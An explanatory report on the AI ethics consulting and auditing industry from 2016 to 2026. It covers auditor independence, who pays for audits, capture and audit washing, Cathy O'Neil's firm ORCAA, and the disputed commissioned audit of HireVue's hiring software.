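# The AI Ethics Consulting and Auditing Industry, 2016 to 2026

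## What AI audits are, who pays for them and what independence means

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or uses it, against criteria fixed in advance. Some companies commission audits to reassure their customers, some laws require them, and researchers and journalists sometimes carry them out without asking the company. Since about 2016 a small industry has grown around auditing. It includes consultants who advise on ethics, firms that check hiring software for bias, bodies that issue certificates and, more recently, organisations that test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities. These services are generally called assurance, which means anything that gives outsiders grounds to trust a claim about a system.

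The industry is young and thinly staffed. Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the auditing company Parity, put the number of reputable firms at 10 to 20 in The Markup's 2021 article *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimated that perhaps a few hundred people worked full time on dedicated safety testing of the leading models. Unlike financial auditors, AI auditors mostly don't work to fixed standards or answer to a regulator. *Auditing algorithms*, a 2022 report from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which four British regulators coordinate their work on digital markets, said that outside heavily regulated sectors such as health and aviation, anyone could enter the market with no check on quality. So a reader can learn little from the word "audit" on a company's website without knowing who did the work,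 for whom, and against what standard.

### Five services

Take an invented company, Pellworth, which sells software that ranks job applicants. A customer has complained that women seem to come out low.

Pellworth first buys ethics advice. A consultant interviews the staff, runs a workshop and recommends that the software stop marking people down for gaps in their careers. The advice may be very good, but the consultant works for Pellworth, much as its lawyers do. Pellworth can ignore the recommendation and doesn't have to tell anyone outside the company about it.

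Next it pays for an evaluation, a test of what a system can do or tends to do. A testing firm feeds the software 5,000 pairs of CVs, identical except that one has a man's first name and the other a woman's, and finds that the man's CV ranks higher in 56% of the pairs. This result is a measurement, and the testing firm does not have to decide whether 56% is tolerable.

An audit adds a criterion and a finding. Suppose the auditor looks at real outcomes and finds that the software put forward 30 of every 100 men and 21 of every 100 women. Auditors divide a group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group to get the impact ratio, which for women here is 0.70. If the criterion is a ratio of at least 0.80, Pellworth has failed, and the auditor reports that. A comparison of this kind across sexes or races is a bias audit. Without a criterion, the auditor could report the 0.70 but not whether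 Pellworth had passed. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum concluded that an audit with no commonly agreed standard behind it "cannot provide assurance, only advice".

Auditors also check claims. If Pellworth tells customers that it deletes applicants' videos after 30 days, an auditor can read the logs to see whether it does. Brundage and colleagues call this verification, and they note that outsiders have done little of it at the leading AI developers, partly because the developers' claims have been too vague to confirm or refute. Buck objects in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* that writers on the subject, including Brundage's group, don't separate producing new facts from judging what a body of evidence shows. The two jobs may well need different people, because someone skilled at testing Pellworth's software is not necessarily a good judge of whether Pellworth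 is a careful company.

Certification is a formal statement that a product, person or organisation meets a published standard. Pellworth pays a certifier, passes the assessment, and puts the certificate on its website. The certificate's value depends on what the standard covers. If the standard covers only how Pellworth manages risk (who is responsible, what records they keep), the company can earn the certificate while its software still ranks women low.

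Accreditation is an official body's recognition, after an examination, that a certifier is competent and impartial. Pellworth cannot buy accreditation directly, but it pays for it indirectly through the certifier's fee if it hires an accredited certifier.

### Hired, in-house and uninvited auditors

Pellworth could have its own staff do the audit. They know the system and can see all of it, but they report to the people whose product they are judging. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit on its own too dependent to give outsiders credible assurance. Pellworth could instead hire an outside firm under a contract that sets what the firm examines and what happens to the results.

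Other auditors work without the company's invitation. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* used 100 automated accounts to watch TikTok videos and work out what the app's recommendation system learned about each of them. Joy Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, showed racial and gender bias in Amazon's face-recognition tool without Amazon's involvement. The company can't narrow the scope of such audits or suppress their results, but the auditors have poor access and sometimes face legal risk for collecting data without permission. Regulators can gain access without an invitation. Australia's competition authority inspected the algorithms of the travel site Trivago and found that they favoured hotels paying Trivago higher commissions.

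*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) reserves "third-party" for auditors whom the audited organisation did not hire, and calls a hired firm "external". Most of the industry uses "third-party audit" more loosely, to mean an audit by any body that neither built nor uses the system, even if the client pays that body.

### Who pays, and what they would like to hear

In the most common commercial arrangement, the organisation being audited, or auditee, chooses and pays its own auditor. Pellworth wants its software to pass quickly, with a result it can publicise. It also has some interest in hearing bad news, because a defect costs it less if an auditor finds it than if a plaintiff does. Developers of leading AI models also hire outside assessors to supply expertise or capacity they lack, a use listed by their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025). This is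 reasonable, though it is closer to consultancy than to a check on the developer. Where the auditor has to give a verdict, Brundage and colleagues see a significant risk of "rubber stamping", which they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Paying a flat fee whatever the finding doesn't remove this risk, because the auditor still wants next year's contract.

A regulator could pay for audits instead, or the money could come from a common pool funded by a levy on every company in the market. A regulator wants findings that it can compare across companies and defend in a dispute, but it may be less keen to learn that a product it has already cleared is dangerous. A pool breaks the link between a company and its auditor, as long as the companies do not run the pool.

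Philanthropy already pays for much of the testing of the leading models. A foundation has no product to sell, so it influences what is tested more than what the tests find. A donor worried about engineered pandemics, for example, will pay for tests of biological knowledge and not for tests of mortgage software. Donors can also have interests of their own. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces financial and personnel ties between the AI industry, charities associated with the effective altruism movement, and the members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of testing organisations founded in December 2025.

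In theory, insurers seem the best placed to pay for audits because they have a financial interest in accurate results, but that interest covers only harms that lead to claims. An insurer that covers Pellworth against discrimination claims loses money if the auditor is too lenient and loses the customer if the auditor is too harsh. But an applicant who never learns why the software ranked her low will not sue, so the harm to her costs the insurer nothing. Some insurers have also responded to the uncertainty by excluding AI from their policies altogether.

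The last group of payers is the customers who rely on the report. An employer thinking of buying Pellworth's software wants to know whether it works and whether using it will lead to a lawsuit. The employer welcomes a frank answer before signing the contract, but less so afterward. Each customer also has a reason to wait for another to pay for the audit. The job applicant is not one of the payers in any of these arrangements.

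Evidence on which arrangement works best is scarce. The main exception is a field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, where changing how auditors got their work and pay changed what they reported. Brundage and colleagues recommended no single model, but they called for urgent research and wanted progress away from direct payment by the end of 2026.

### Six questions about independence

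Independence is freedom from financial, personal or contractual ties that could bias an auditor's judgment. Almost every auditor claims to be independent, so the claim is not much use unless it is broken into parts that an outsider can check. Much of what follows also appears in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories about evaluators who work inside AI companies.

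1. Who selects the auditor? A company that chooses can shop for a lenient one, and an auditor with a reputation for harshness loses work without anyone leaning on it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) describes safety claims about AI as resting entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors that they picked. That is a little too strong, since British and American government institutes also test models, but developers submit to those tests voluntarily.

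2. Who pays, and how large a share of the auditor's income does that payer supply? In other fields the usual danger line is 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees from one client. Brundage and colleagues doubt that auditors of the leading AI developers can stay below it, because there are so few such developers.

3. What else does the auditor sell to the client, or hope to get from it? Consulting work is the familiar problem, and jobs are another. The forum's own standard, AEF-1, includes a checklist question on whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. As Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out, someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it in hand, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. AEF-1 does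 contain a general duty to disclose conflicts, so a scrupulous evaluator would mention the offer anyway. Rules of this kind exist for the other sort.

4. What may the auditor see? Cen and Alur set the minimum at black-box access, meaning that the auditor can put any query to the system and observe the output, without seeing the workings. This is enough to catch Pellworth's software ranking women low. It cannot show what Pellworth's managers knew about it. For that an auditor needs internal records and interviews with staff.

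5. What may the auditor publish? Nondisclosure agreements cover almost all commissioned audit reports, according to The Markup, and Chowdhury has turned down work because the client insisted on reviewing the report before its release. The AI Evaluator Forum would allow companies to redact only for a limited time and on narrow grounds, such as security or customers' privacy. Where an auditor publishes a conclusion but not the facts beneath it, the reader has nothing to go on except trust in the auditor, and the answers to the other questions matter all the more.

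6. Who can punish the auditor? A client can drop it, cut off its access or sue it. A professional overseer, if there is one, can strike it off for shoddy work. The healthy arrangement is for the overseer to have power over the auditor and the client to have none. Hence the forum's call for protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and the proposal by Brundage and colleagues for an AI counterpart to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects and disciplines the auditors of listed companies in the United States.

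Auditors rarely do well on all six. The *Wall Street Journal*'s reporters chose their own target, spent their employer's money and published what they found, but they never saw TikTok's code. An evaluator working inside an AI company may see a great deal but need permission to describe it. Strict independence rules also leave fewer people who can do the work, because many experts on the leading models own shares in the companies that make them. Brundage and colleagues would therefore bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company under audit, but let other team members take part if they disclose theirs.

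### Capture and audit washing

Capture is the process by which an auditor or a standards body comes to serve those it is meant to check. It seldom requires a bribe. An evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill for access to its next model has a reason to soften its criticism, even if the developer never asks it to. This makes capture hard to prove. Bak-Coleman calls the evaluations that AEF-1 governs "clearly captured", but a shared donor or a former employer justifies closer scrutiny of a finding without showing that the finding changed.

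Audit washing is a client's use of a narrow or weak audit to suggest that a system is safer or fairer than the audit showed. Pellworth's auditor might examine one product, for sales jobs, in one country, and say so on the first page. If Pellworth then announces that independent auditors have found its technology fair, it misleads the public even though the auditor has done nothing wrong. Auditor capture and audit washing reinforce each other, because a captured auditor will agree to the narrow scope that makes such an announcement possible. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) includes a warning that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

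### Why the demand appeared around 2016

By the mid-2010s, software was helping to decide who got a loan, a job interview or bail, and the people affected generally could not find out how. Researchers had begun to treat auditing as a way to study such systems from outside. A workshop proposal from the University of Michigan's *Auditing Algorithms* project cites well-publicised trouble at Google, Facebook, Airbnb and Uber as having prompted this new kind of research.

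In May 2016 the Obama White House issued a report on big data and civil rights. Using case studies of credit, employment, higher education and criminal justice, the report showed how data analysis could expose discrimination, but also hide or worsen it. One of its recommendations was to "promote academic research and industry development of algorithmic auditing and external testing". The auditing industry had little to sell at the time, and the report did not require any company to submit to an audit. Five years later, The Markup found that companies still rarely hired auditors. They had no obligation to do so, and several auditors said that potential clients feared scrutiny might bring legal trouble.

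In a 2016 post on the blog mathbabe, *White House report on big data and civil rights*, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil quoted the recommendation and added, "this is what I want to do with my life, after my book tour." She went on to run ORCAA, one of the first of these firms.

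## Firms that sold AI ethics advice from 2016

O'Neil announced her company, O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), on her blog mathbabe on 22 July 2016. She planned to start it as a consultancy and "eventually, if all goes well" turn it into a more formal auditor with open methods and toolkits. She had a web page and a legal filing but no clients. She was still learning the trade, and that day a friend had pointed her to a technique from economics that splits a gap between two groups into the part that comes from their different circumstances and the part that comes from the same circumstances counting differently for each group. She noted that such tests detect a problem without showing how to address it, and asked her readers for suggestions.

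Big accounting and consulting firms, small ethics advisers, and software start-ups soon entered the market too. All of them had difficulty because companies had little reason to pay someone to find fault with them.

### ORCAA's first ten years

The idea for ORCAA grew out of a court case, which O'Neil described in Super Data Science Podcast's *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On, with Dr. Cathy O’Neil* (2026). While writing *Weapons of Math Destruction*, her 2016 book on harmful algorithms, she worked for the Attorney General of Illinois against a payday lender that made borrowers buy sham insurance. The lender's employees claimed under questioning to have forgotten how the business ran, so she reconstructed it from the data. With the insurance included, borrowers were paying more than 500% interest a year, when the legal limit was about 36%. One graph of the harm persuaded the judge,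 and the company had to pay its customers back. Nobody used the measure again after the case ended, but O'Neil thought every lender should have to report it each quarter.

She wanted ORCAA to set standards of this sort for hiring software, and she expected employers to come to her once they learned that their software might break anti-discrimination law, but most did not come. She hints that the November 2016 presidential election contributed to this, presumably because it made enforcement less likely.

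ORCAA's clients included the hiring-software company HireVue, the states of Illinois and Colorado, and the city of Amsterdam, according to *AI auditing* (2024), a survey of who carries out audits and what results from them. ORCAA had little control over what its clients did with its work. O'Neil said in an undated AlgorithmWatch interview, *Lawmakers should provide rule-based descriptions*, that the firm had written only one audit document for public use. It was for Rentlogic, which rates apartment buildings, and the contract didn't require Rentlogic to release it.

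ORCAA starts an audit by asking for whom a system fails. Using a framework it calls the Ethical Matrix, the firm lists the system's stakeholders and how it could go wrong for each. Auditors must then find a way to measure each serious concern. In *Auditing as policy*, a 2023 note to the OECD, O'Neil gave the example of a program that scores job applicants from 1 to 100 and sorts them into low, medium and high tiers. An auditor worried about bias against women could compare average scores, the share of each sex in each tier, or the share invited to interview, but each comparison would miss something. Someone must also decide what result is acceptable and what happens if the system falls short. O'Neil acknowledged that the method suits narrow uses. She considered ChatGPT and Facebook's news feed impossible to audit comprehensively, and recommended examining specific harms one at a time, such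 as eating disorders among teenage users.

In 2026 ORCAA was still a small firm, with three staff and nine affiliates on its website. It sold audits, bias tests (including those that New York City requires), governance advice, training, and the design of "cockpits", sets of live measurements that show a client when a system is going wrong. The website lists no prices. O'Neil told the podcast that she is "not cheap" but not that expensive either.

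O'Neil's private clients disappeared after Donald Trump's re-election, she said, because fear of regulators and lawsuits had usually brought them in. Federal agencies stopped calling too. ORCAA now works with law firms on class actions and with state attorneys general. When a TikTok representative asked her for the third time to help defend a lawsuit over harm to young women, she refused and realised that she would rather work for the other side. People who have been harmed can seldom afford an expert, so she helped found OCEAN, a non-profit that offers data analysis to their lawyers. One of these lawyers represents parents whose children killed themselves after talking to chatbots. OCEAN needs charitable funding, which O'Neil finds hard to raise.

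Her evidence in such cases is statistical. A woman rejected by a hiring program can rarely prove that her sex was the reason, because she may have been rejected for a legitimate one. With data on thousands of applicants, an expert can show that the program treats women worse as a group and can estimate what the company owes them. Courts can also order a defendant to hand over data, which her corporate clients could withhold. The work isn't neutral, since a plaintiff's lawyer wants her to find harm as much as HireVue wanted a clean result. But the defendant can hire its own expert and cross-examine her, and a confidential audit report can't be challenged in this way.

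### The deniability problem

O'Neil told The Markup in 2021 that when she failed to get a job, it was most often because of the prospective client's lawyers. They feared that if she found a problem the company couldn't fix, the company would have "lost plausible deniability" and might become "the next cigarette company".

Suppose the managers of Pellworth, the invented seller of hiring software, suspect that the software marks women down. They estimate a 1 in 50 chance of losing a lawsuit over it, at a cost of $3 million, so their expected loss is $60,000. If an audit finds a fault that a programmer can fix in a week, Pellworth is better off knowing. If the fault runs through the whole product, Pellworth must either withdraw the product or keep selling it with a report on file that proves it knew, which would make a lawsuit easier to lose and more expensive. Pellworth therefore has a stronger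 reason to avoid an audit when it expects a worse finding.

Others in the industry had met the same attitude. For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) interviewed Liz O'Sullivan, then chief executive of Parity, who said legal teams believed that not knowing about a model's discrimination gave them some protection. An audit lead at a social media company said that if they investigated their data, they would find a problem and then have to fix it.

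This is weaker legal advice than it sounds, because American employment law can hold an employer liable for a selection method that disadvantages one group even if nobody intended it. But ignorance does keep a damaging document out of a plaintiff's hands, and that may be all the company needs if no regulator is checking either.

As a result, the companies that volunteer for audits tend to be the ones that need them least. O'Neil told AlgorithmWatch that her clients tended to have "really good and thoughtful algorithms", while the makers of the destructive ones would never hire her. Even if every voluntary audit were honest, the published audits taken together would make the industry look better than it is.

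Software buyers, by contrast, can reject a bad product without having to repair it. An analyst at a large company was among the first to respond to O'Neil's 2016 announcement. The analyst wanted someone to check models supplied by outside consultants, because the company wasn't allowed to see how they worked. O'Neil later tried to sell audits to employers that used other firms' hiring software, arguing that they would be "on the hook" if it discriminated, but they didn't believe her. Holistic AI, which sells governance software and audits, has had more success with buyers. Its co-founder Emre Kazim told Tech Monitor that medium-sized and large companies often ask for its opinion before they buy an AI system.

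### What the other suppliers sold

The large professional firms could avoid the problem most easily, because they could sell services that didn't end in a finding. According to *Auditing of AI* (2024), EY was offering services to make clients' AI ethical and lawful by 2018, and Deloitte, KPMG and PwC were doing so by 2020. Rumman Chowdhury was Accenture's global lead for responsible AI until she left in 2020. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) cites the firms' sales language, in which PwC had a toolkit for governing AI from end to end and KPMG promised to expose risks without "compromising on innovation". A client who buys such a framework gets policies, committees and training, but no written finding that its product discriminates.

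These practices belonged to firms with enormous revenues from accounting, tax and technology consulting, so they didn't need to support themselves through ethics work. The firms also already had relationships with most of the companies that might need an audit. They were weaker on specialist skill, but they could buy it in. Deloitte, for instance, announced a partnership with the start-up Chatterbox Labs in March 2021, as the AI Now Institute records. Terzis and colleagues doubt that the small firms will stay independent for long, because mergers left the accounting industry with four dominant firms.

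Small ethics advisers sold their judgment. They included Ethical Resolve, which the technology-ethics researcher Jacob Metcalf helped found, and Reid Blackman's firm, Virtue. The argument for hiring them is that software can't settle the hard questions. As Blackman told Costanza-Chock and colleagues, a system cannot be fair by every mathematical definition at once, so someone must choose the definition that suits the use. These firms are commercially weak because their advice takes a skilled person's time, they have to sell it afresh to each client, and a client short of money can do without it.

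The law firm bnh.ai, later renamed Luminos.Law, had the neatest answer to the deniability problem. It advertised much of its work as "privileged and confidential", meaning that clients could hope to keep their communications with the firm out of court. This may well have persuaded some companies to examine systems they would otherwise have left alone, but it also kept outsiders from learning what the firm had found or whether anyone had acted on it. *AI auditing* lists a bias calculator and an audit of an open language model among the firm's public work, but reports no evident effect on practice.

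Other companies sold software. Arthur, which O'Sullivan co-founded, offered a dashboard that would alert a lender if, say, its model began rejecting more women months after launch. Such monitoring is useful because data and models change, so a one-off audit goes out of date, as Andrew Burt of bnh.ai told VentureBeat in early 2021. Investors also prefer software businesses, because a start-up can sell the same program to a hundred clients and charge them every year, while each new audit needs more auditors. Terzis and colleagues list Arthur, Holistic AI and BABL AI among the start-ups that had raised seed funding, the first round of outside investment.

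Many of these firms did both kinds of work. Kazim said Holistic AI's work ranged from a presentation on good practice, which might give the client little more than a "reputational boost", to a forensic examination of the client's data and code. BABL AI and Eticas worked more like ORCAA, taking on audits case by case. BABL AI's clients included the exam-monitoring company Proctorio, and Eticas's included the city of Barcelona. The same few people moved between suppliers and potential clients. Chowdhury founded Parity after leaving Accenture. Within months she was running machine-learning ethics at Twitter, and O'Sullivan had left Arthur to take over Parity.

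### Selling advice to the company under audit

An accountant who keeps a company's books shouldn't audit them, because she would be checking her own work. For the same reason, a consultant who designs a company's AI policy shouldn't later audit the company against it. The consultant is less likely than an outsider to notice if the policy is useless.

The supplier also has a financial conflict of interest, even when different staff do the two jobs. Suppose Pellworth pays a supplier $50,000 for an audit and $200,000 a year for monitoring software. If the audit is harsh, the supplier risks losing the software contract. The sums can be much larger at the biggest firms. KPMG and Microsoft have a multibillion-dollar agreement that covers AI services, so outsiders shouldn't rely on a KPMG audit of a Microsoft product unless very strong protections are in place.

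Commercial pressure doesn't always favour a clean report, because a firm that sells governance advice profits from finding that a client needs more governance. The findings that suit it best are serious enough to justify further work but mild enough to keep the client, such as missing documentation or an untrained team. A finding that the client should stop using the system threatens the firm's income.

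ORCAA has this conflict too, since it sells audits alongside governance advice and cockpit design. There is no sign that it has softened a finding for that reason, and O'Neil has been more open about the problem than most. She told AlgorithmWatch that the trouble was partly that the client pays, and partly that nobody understood algorithms well enough to tell a good audit from a bad one. Publishing the audit method would help with the second problem, but she told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that if she demanded disclosure, clients "simply won't hire me". *Outsider Oversight* (2022) found many precedents in other fields for auditors being compromised because the organisations they checked had selected, paid or employed them.

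### What auditors said in 2022

*Who Audits the Auditors?* remains the best early study of people in the trade. Costanza-Chock and colleagues listed 438 people at 189 organisations whose work related to AI audits, interviewed leading practitioners, and sent a survey to contacts at all 189 organisations. Of the 152 people who replied, 56 had personally taken part in an audit. Some had audited their own employer's systems, some had audited other companies under contract, and some had audited companies without a contract.

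The auditors said their two biggest barriers were getting companies to agree to an audit and the cost of doing one. They also had little power over companies that did agree. Of the 43 who answered a question about unmet needs, 28 (65%) could not get a commitment to fix problems within a set time, and 23 (53%) could not require changes before a system went into use. About 80% had recommended changes that the company did not make.

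The last figure, which people often cite, counts auditors who had at least one recommendation that wasn't adopted, so an auditor who saw forty-nine of fifty adopted would still count. It is easy to misread as meaning that companies ignored 80% of recommendations. The 65% is more informative because it concerns what clients were willing to promise in the first place.

Only 7% of the auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. Of the 43 asked to share their methods, 7 linked to documentation and 4 to results. Several cited confidentiality agreements as a reason for not sharing. 82% of respondents wanted the law to require at least some disclosure, and 95% wanted it to require audits. Auditors would profit from compulsory audits, so their support is weak evidence in favour of them, but most of the 152 respondents were not auditors.

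The sample was small, mostly American and drawn from a field where people knew each other. Respondents named O'Neil most often when asked for the best auditors in the field, and Raji and Buolamwini, who were running the survey, were also among the favourites. ORCAA's website now lists Raji as an affiliate. The answers may still be true, but 28 people out of 43 is weak evidence for a claim about a whole industry.

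In 2022, Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez interviewed 34 auditors at 23 organisations in seven countries for *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024). They found that audits followed the stages of a financial audit (planning, performing and reporting) but seldom included a report to outsiders or a robust measure of the audit's success. The auditors concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability, and gave little attention to less technical issues.

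### The charge of ethics washing

Clients don't have to publish findings or act on them, and critics say many are buying a reputation. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) describes ethics washing as what happens when ethics becomes "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". A company can do this without an audit, using only a set of principles and a well-known adviser.

Some of the best-known accusations came from insiders. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) recounts how Rodrigo Ochigame, then a graduate student at MIT, watched the Partnership on AI, a body founded by technology companies, turn political questions about criminal justice into technical ones. Ochigame said its recommendations "aligned consistently with the corporate agenda". That account concerns a policy body and doesn't show that paid consultants did the same. Chowdhury addressed paid services more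 directly when she told VentureBeat that there was "grift to be done" by selling ethics washing as algorithmic auditing. She was particularly worried about start-ups that had to grow their revenue.

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people who were responsible for ethics at large technology companies or had made it their mission there. The interviewees were sincere, and some bluntly criticized their own industry, but they had to make their case in terms the company already accepted. One summed up the commercial argument by saying that ethics "never makes you money" but can save a lot of it. A company that accepts this argument will deal with the faults likely to cost it money and may leave the rest. Metcalf also knew the problem from the supplier's side, as a co-founder of Ethical Resolve.

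*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mainly with current and former ethics workers at technology firms. The workers' colleagues were usually friendly, but launch dates, performance targets that ignored ethics, and constant reorganisation, which gave one intern three bosses in three months, got in the way. Engineers given a fairness tool would ask what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%, and often there was no agreed answer. Ethics workers who pressed a concern put their own careers at some risk.

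The same interviews also contain the best support for the consultants' defence, which is that someone with access can change a product before it reaches the public, while an outside critic can only complain afterwards. Ethics workers did sometimes get products changed, especially when a team consulted them at the design stage. One very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and told product teams that she was there to help them make a better product. Ali and colleagues concluded that "ethics washing" was too simple a description. (One of the four worked at Google, and the companies' confidentiality agreements kept many other people from taking part, so the sample may lean either way.)

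This defence is stronger for employees than for consultants. An employee can build alliances over years and hear about a product early in its design. A consultant starts only when the client hires them, often sees less, and leaves when the contract ends. In the 2022 survey, no in-house auditor lacked the necessary access to data or technical details, but 58% of the hired outsiders did. Uninvited auditors had even less access to companies, yet *AI auditing* credits journalists with the most consequential audits of any group it examined, including work that led to changes at Facebook, Amazon and Google. It found the direct effects of ORCAA, Eticas and BABL AI unclear. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since a journalist's successes are public and a consultant's may be covered by a confidentiality agreement, but outsiders cannot give consultants credit for successes that are kept confidential.

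Several of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed described cases in which the right answer was to leave AI out of a feature. Even an adviser with good access will find that hard to recommend if she gained her access by promising a better product.

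## The commissioned audits of HireVue and pymetrics

In 2020 two companies that sell hiring software, HireVue and pymetrics, paid outsiders to audit them and later made the results public. Few clients do this, so the two cases are some of the best evidence of what a commissioned audit involves. HireVue hired ORCAA, Cathy O'Neil's firm, and pymetrics hired computer scientists at Northeastern University in Boston. Both companies passed, but the auditors had examined very different things, and HireVue then made stronger claims about its audit than ORCAA had.

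### The complaint against HireVue

HireVue's software records job applicants as they answer set questions on a webcam. Employers can watch the videos themselves or have an algorithm score them. About 20% of customers used the algorithm in early 2021, as Kahn reported in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021).

For years HireVue's algorithm scored job applicants partly on their faces. *In re HireVue* sets out a complaint that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, made to the Federal Trade Commission on 6 November 2019. According to EPIC, HireVue said that faces accounted for 10% to 30% of an applicant's score. EPIC accused the company of deception because it denied using facial recognition. HireVue presumably meant that it did not identify people by their faces, but the Commission's definition also covers software that reads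 expressions or emotions. EPIC also accused HireVue of unfairness, arguing that secret algorithms were keeping people from getting jobs, and that applicants could neither see their scores nor realistically avoid the software, since hundreds of major employers used it. In the same year Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the fairness expert on HireVue's advisory board, resigned because the company would not drop video analysis.

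HireVue stopped including facial analysis in new assessments in March 2020, according to SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*. VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* reports that Kevin Parker, then HireVue's chief executive, attributed the decision to bad press and an internal review. Lindsey Zuloaga, the chief data scientist, told Kahn that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a typical model's predictive power, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. If both this and the earlier figure of 10% to 30% are right, applicants' faces had affected their scores considerably while adding very little predictive power.

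ORCAA carried out its audit in April and May 2020, so the audit cannot have caused the change. HireVue was still using facial analysis in existing assessments at the time, and left it in each one until its annual review. As Engler (2021) pointed out in *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*, this meant that the company would go on scoring some applicants partly on their faces into 2021.

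### What ORCAA examined

ORCAA's eight-page *Description of Algorithmic Audit*, dated 15 December 2020, covers HireVue's pre-built assessments for early-career applicants, including students recruited on campus. The assessments combine a recorded interview with games, and they score each applicant in eight areas, such as communication, adaptability and cognitive ability. In the case ORCAA studied, the employer invited the top-ranked applicants to an in-person interview, rejected the bottom-ranked ones and had someone review the rest.

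HireVue also built custom assessments, which predict how well an applicant would do in a particular job, such as how much they would sell. ORCAA did not audit these, though they are arguably the riskier product, because a model trained on past performance reviews can learn any prejudice in those reviews.

The auditors worked mainly by interviewing people and reading documents. They spoke to HireVue's data scientists, psychologists, lawyers and product staff, to one client and one fairness researcher, and to three organisations that represent minority or neuro-atypical applicants. ORCAA entered their concerns in its Ethical Matrix, agreed with HireVue on which were most pressing, and listed what HireVue would do about each. It described the process as "an extended conversation". The auditors also tried the games as candidates would, according to HR Brew's *What does an “audit” for bias in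 automated hiring tech really mean?* (2022). They did not look at the code or the data HireVue used to train its models.

This method revealed at least one problem that reading the code might have missed. The software was setting aside about 5% of videos for a person to score, because the applicant was inaudible or had said too little. An analysis prompted by the audit showed that the rate differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority applicants more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue checked that its training data contained enough short answers and then let the algorithm score them, which closed the gap. But ORCAA gave no figures for how these applicants scored afterwards, so it isn't clear that the change helped them. Some may have received a low mark from the algorithm when previously a person would have scored them.

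Other work was unfinished. For example, HireVue had compared the scores of native and non-native English speakers but had not yet looked at regional accents.

ORCAA judged discrimination by the four-fifths rule, from the US government's 1978 guidelines on how employers select staff. Under the rule, a group has suffered adverse impact if its impact ratio is below 0.80. Small samples can produce a low ratio by chance, so HireVue also tested for statistical significance and would not release an assessment that failed both tests. If the evidence was inconclusive, HireVue advised employers not to use the assessment to reject people.

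ORCAA reported that every assessment met the legal standard for race, ethnicity, gender and age, but it published no ratios and relied on HireVue's own testing. It also acknowledged taking HireVue's word that the company had made the fixes listed in the report.

### "Work as advertised"

The first of ORCAA's main findings begins, "The assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", referring to the pre-built assessments for early-career hiring. HireVue (2021) quoted the line in its press release of 12 January 2021 but changed "The assessments" to "[HireVue] assessments", which made the finding appear to cover everything the company sold.

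The release went on to say that ORCAA had audited an assessment for early-career candidates, but it called this "a representative use case". ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall". The release left out ORCAA's statement that this was "not a comprehensive audit".

Even with the right scope, "work as advertised" is a modest finding because it only means that a product matches its maker's claims. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* distinguishes an audit, which measures a company against an outside standard, from an assessment, which measures it against its own goals and is less rigorous. ORCAA did some of each. The four-fifths rule is an outside standard, but much of the report describes HireVue's plans for addressing concerns that HireVue had helped to rank.

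HireVue announced the end of facial analysis in the same release. It said accurately that it had made this change "independently" and early in 2020. Still, readers could easily think the change was connected to the audit, and the headline of Kahn's article in *Fortune* mentioned both.

Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, accused HireVue in *Fast Company* of misrepresenting the audit. He said that ORCAA had not examined the products that critics had complained about, which used facial analysis or predicted job performance. He did not quote the report because he had to agree not to share it in any way before he could download it. Auditors were annoyed too. Liz O'Sullivan of Arthur told The Markup that HireVue was undermining the whole field by turning "very thoughtful analysis into marketing collateral".

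HireVue rejected the criticism. Parker told VentureBeat that the company had not mischaracterised the audit and he was proud of the outcome. The company pointed out to The Markup that it had made the report available and that the release named the specific scenario. Zuloaga added that HireVue had been open to any kind of audit and had not limited ORCAA's access, and that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use case. She still called the case representative because it overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates took.

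She may well be right about who wanted the narrow scope. Engler took the report to show that ORCAA had proposed broader examinations, but its eight pages contain no such proposal. They record that ORCAA pressed HireVue to pick a "challenging" case because more can be learned from hard examples. That doesn't excuse HireVue's use of the word "representative" in its release, though. ORCAA had plainly stated that its findings applied only to the case it had considered, and HireVue had that statement when it wrote the release.

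ORCAA did not correct its client in public. O'Neil declined to comment to Engler and told The Markup that she could not comment. Jacob Appel, ORCAA's chief strategist, told VentureBeat only that any complaints about the release should be seen in light of the lack of legal standards. His point was fair, but an auditor who can't or won't object to being misquoted gives the public little protection.

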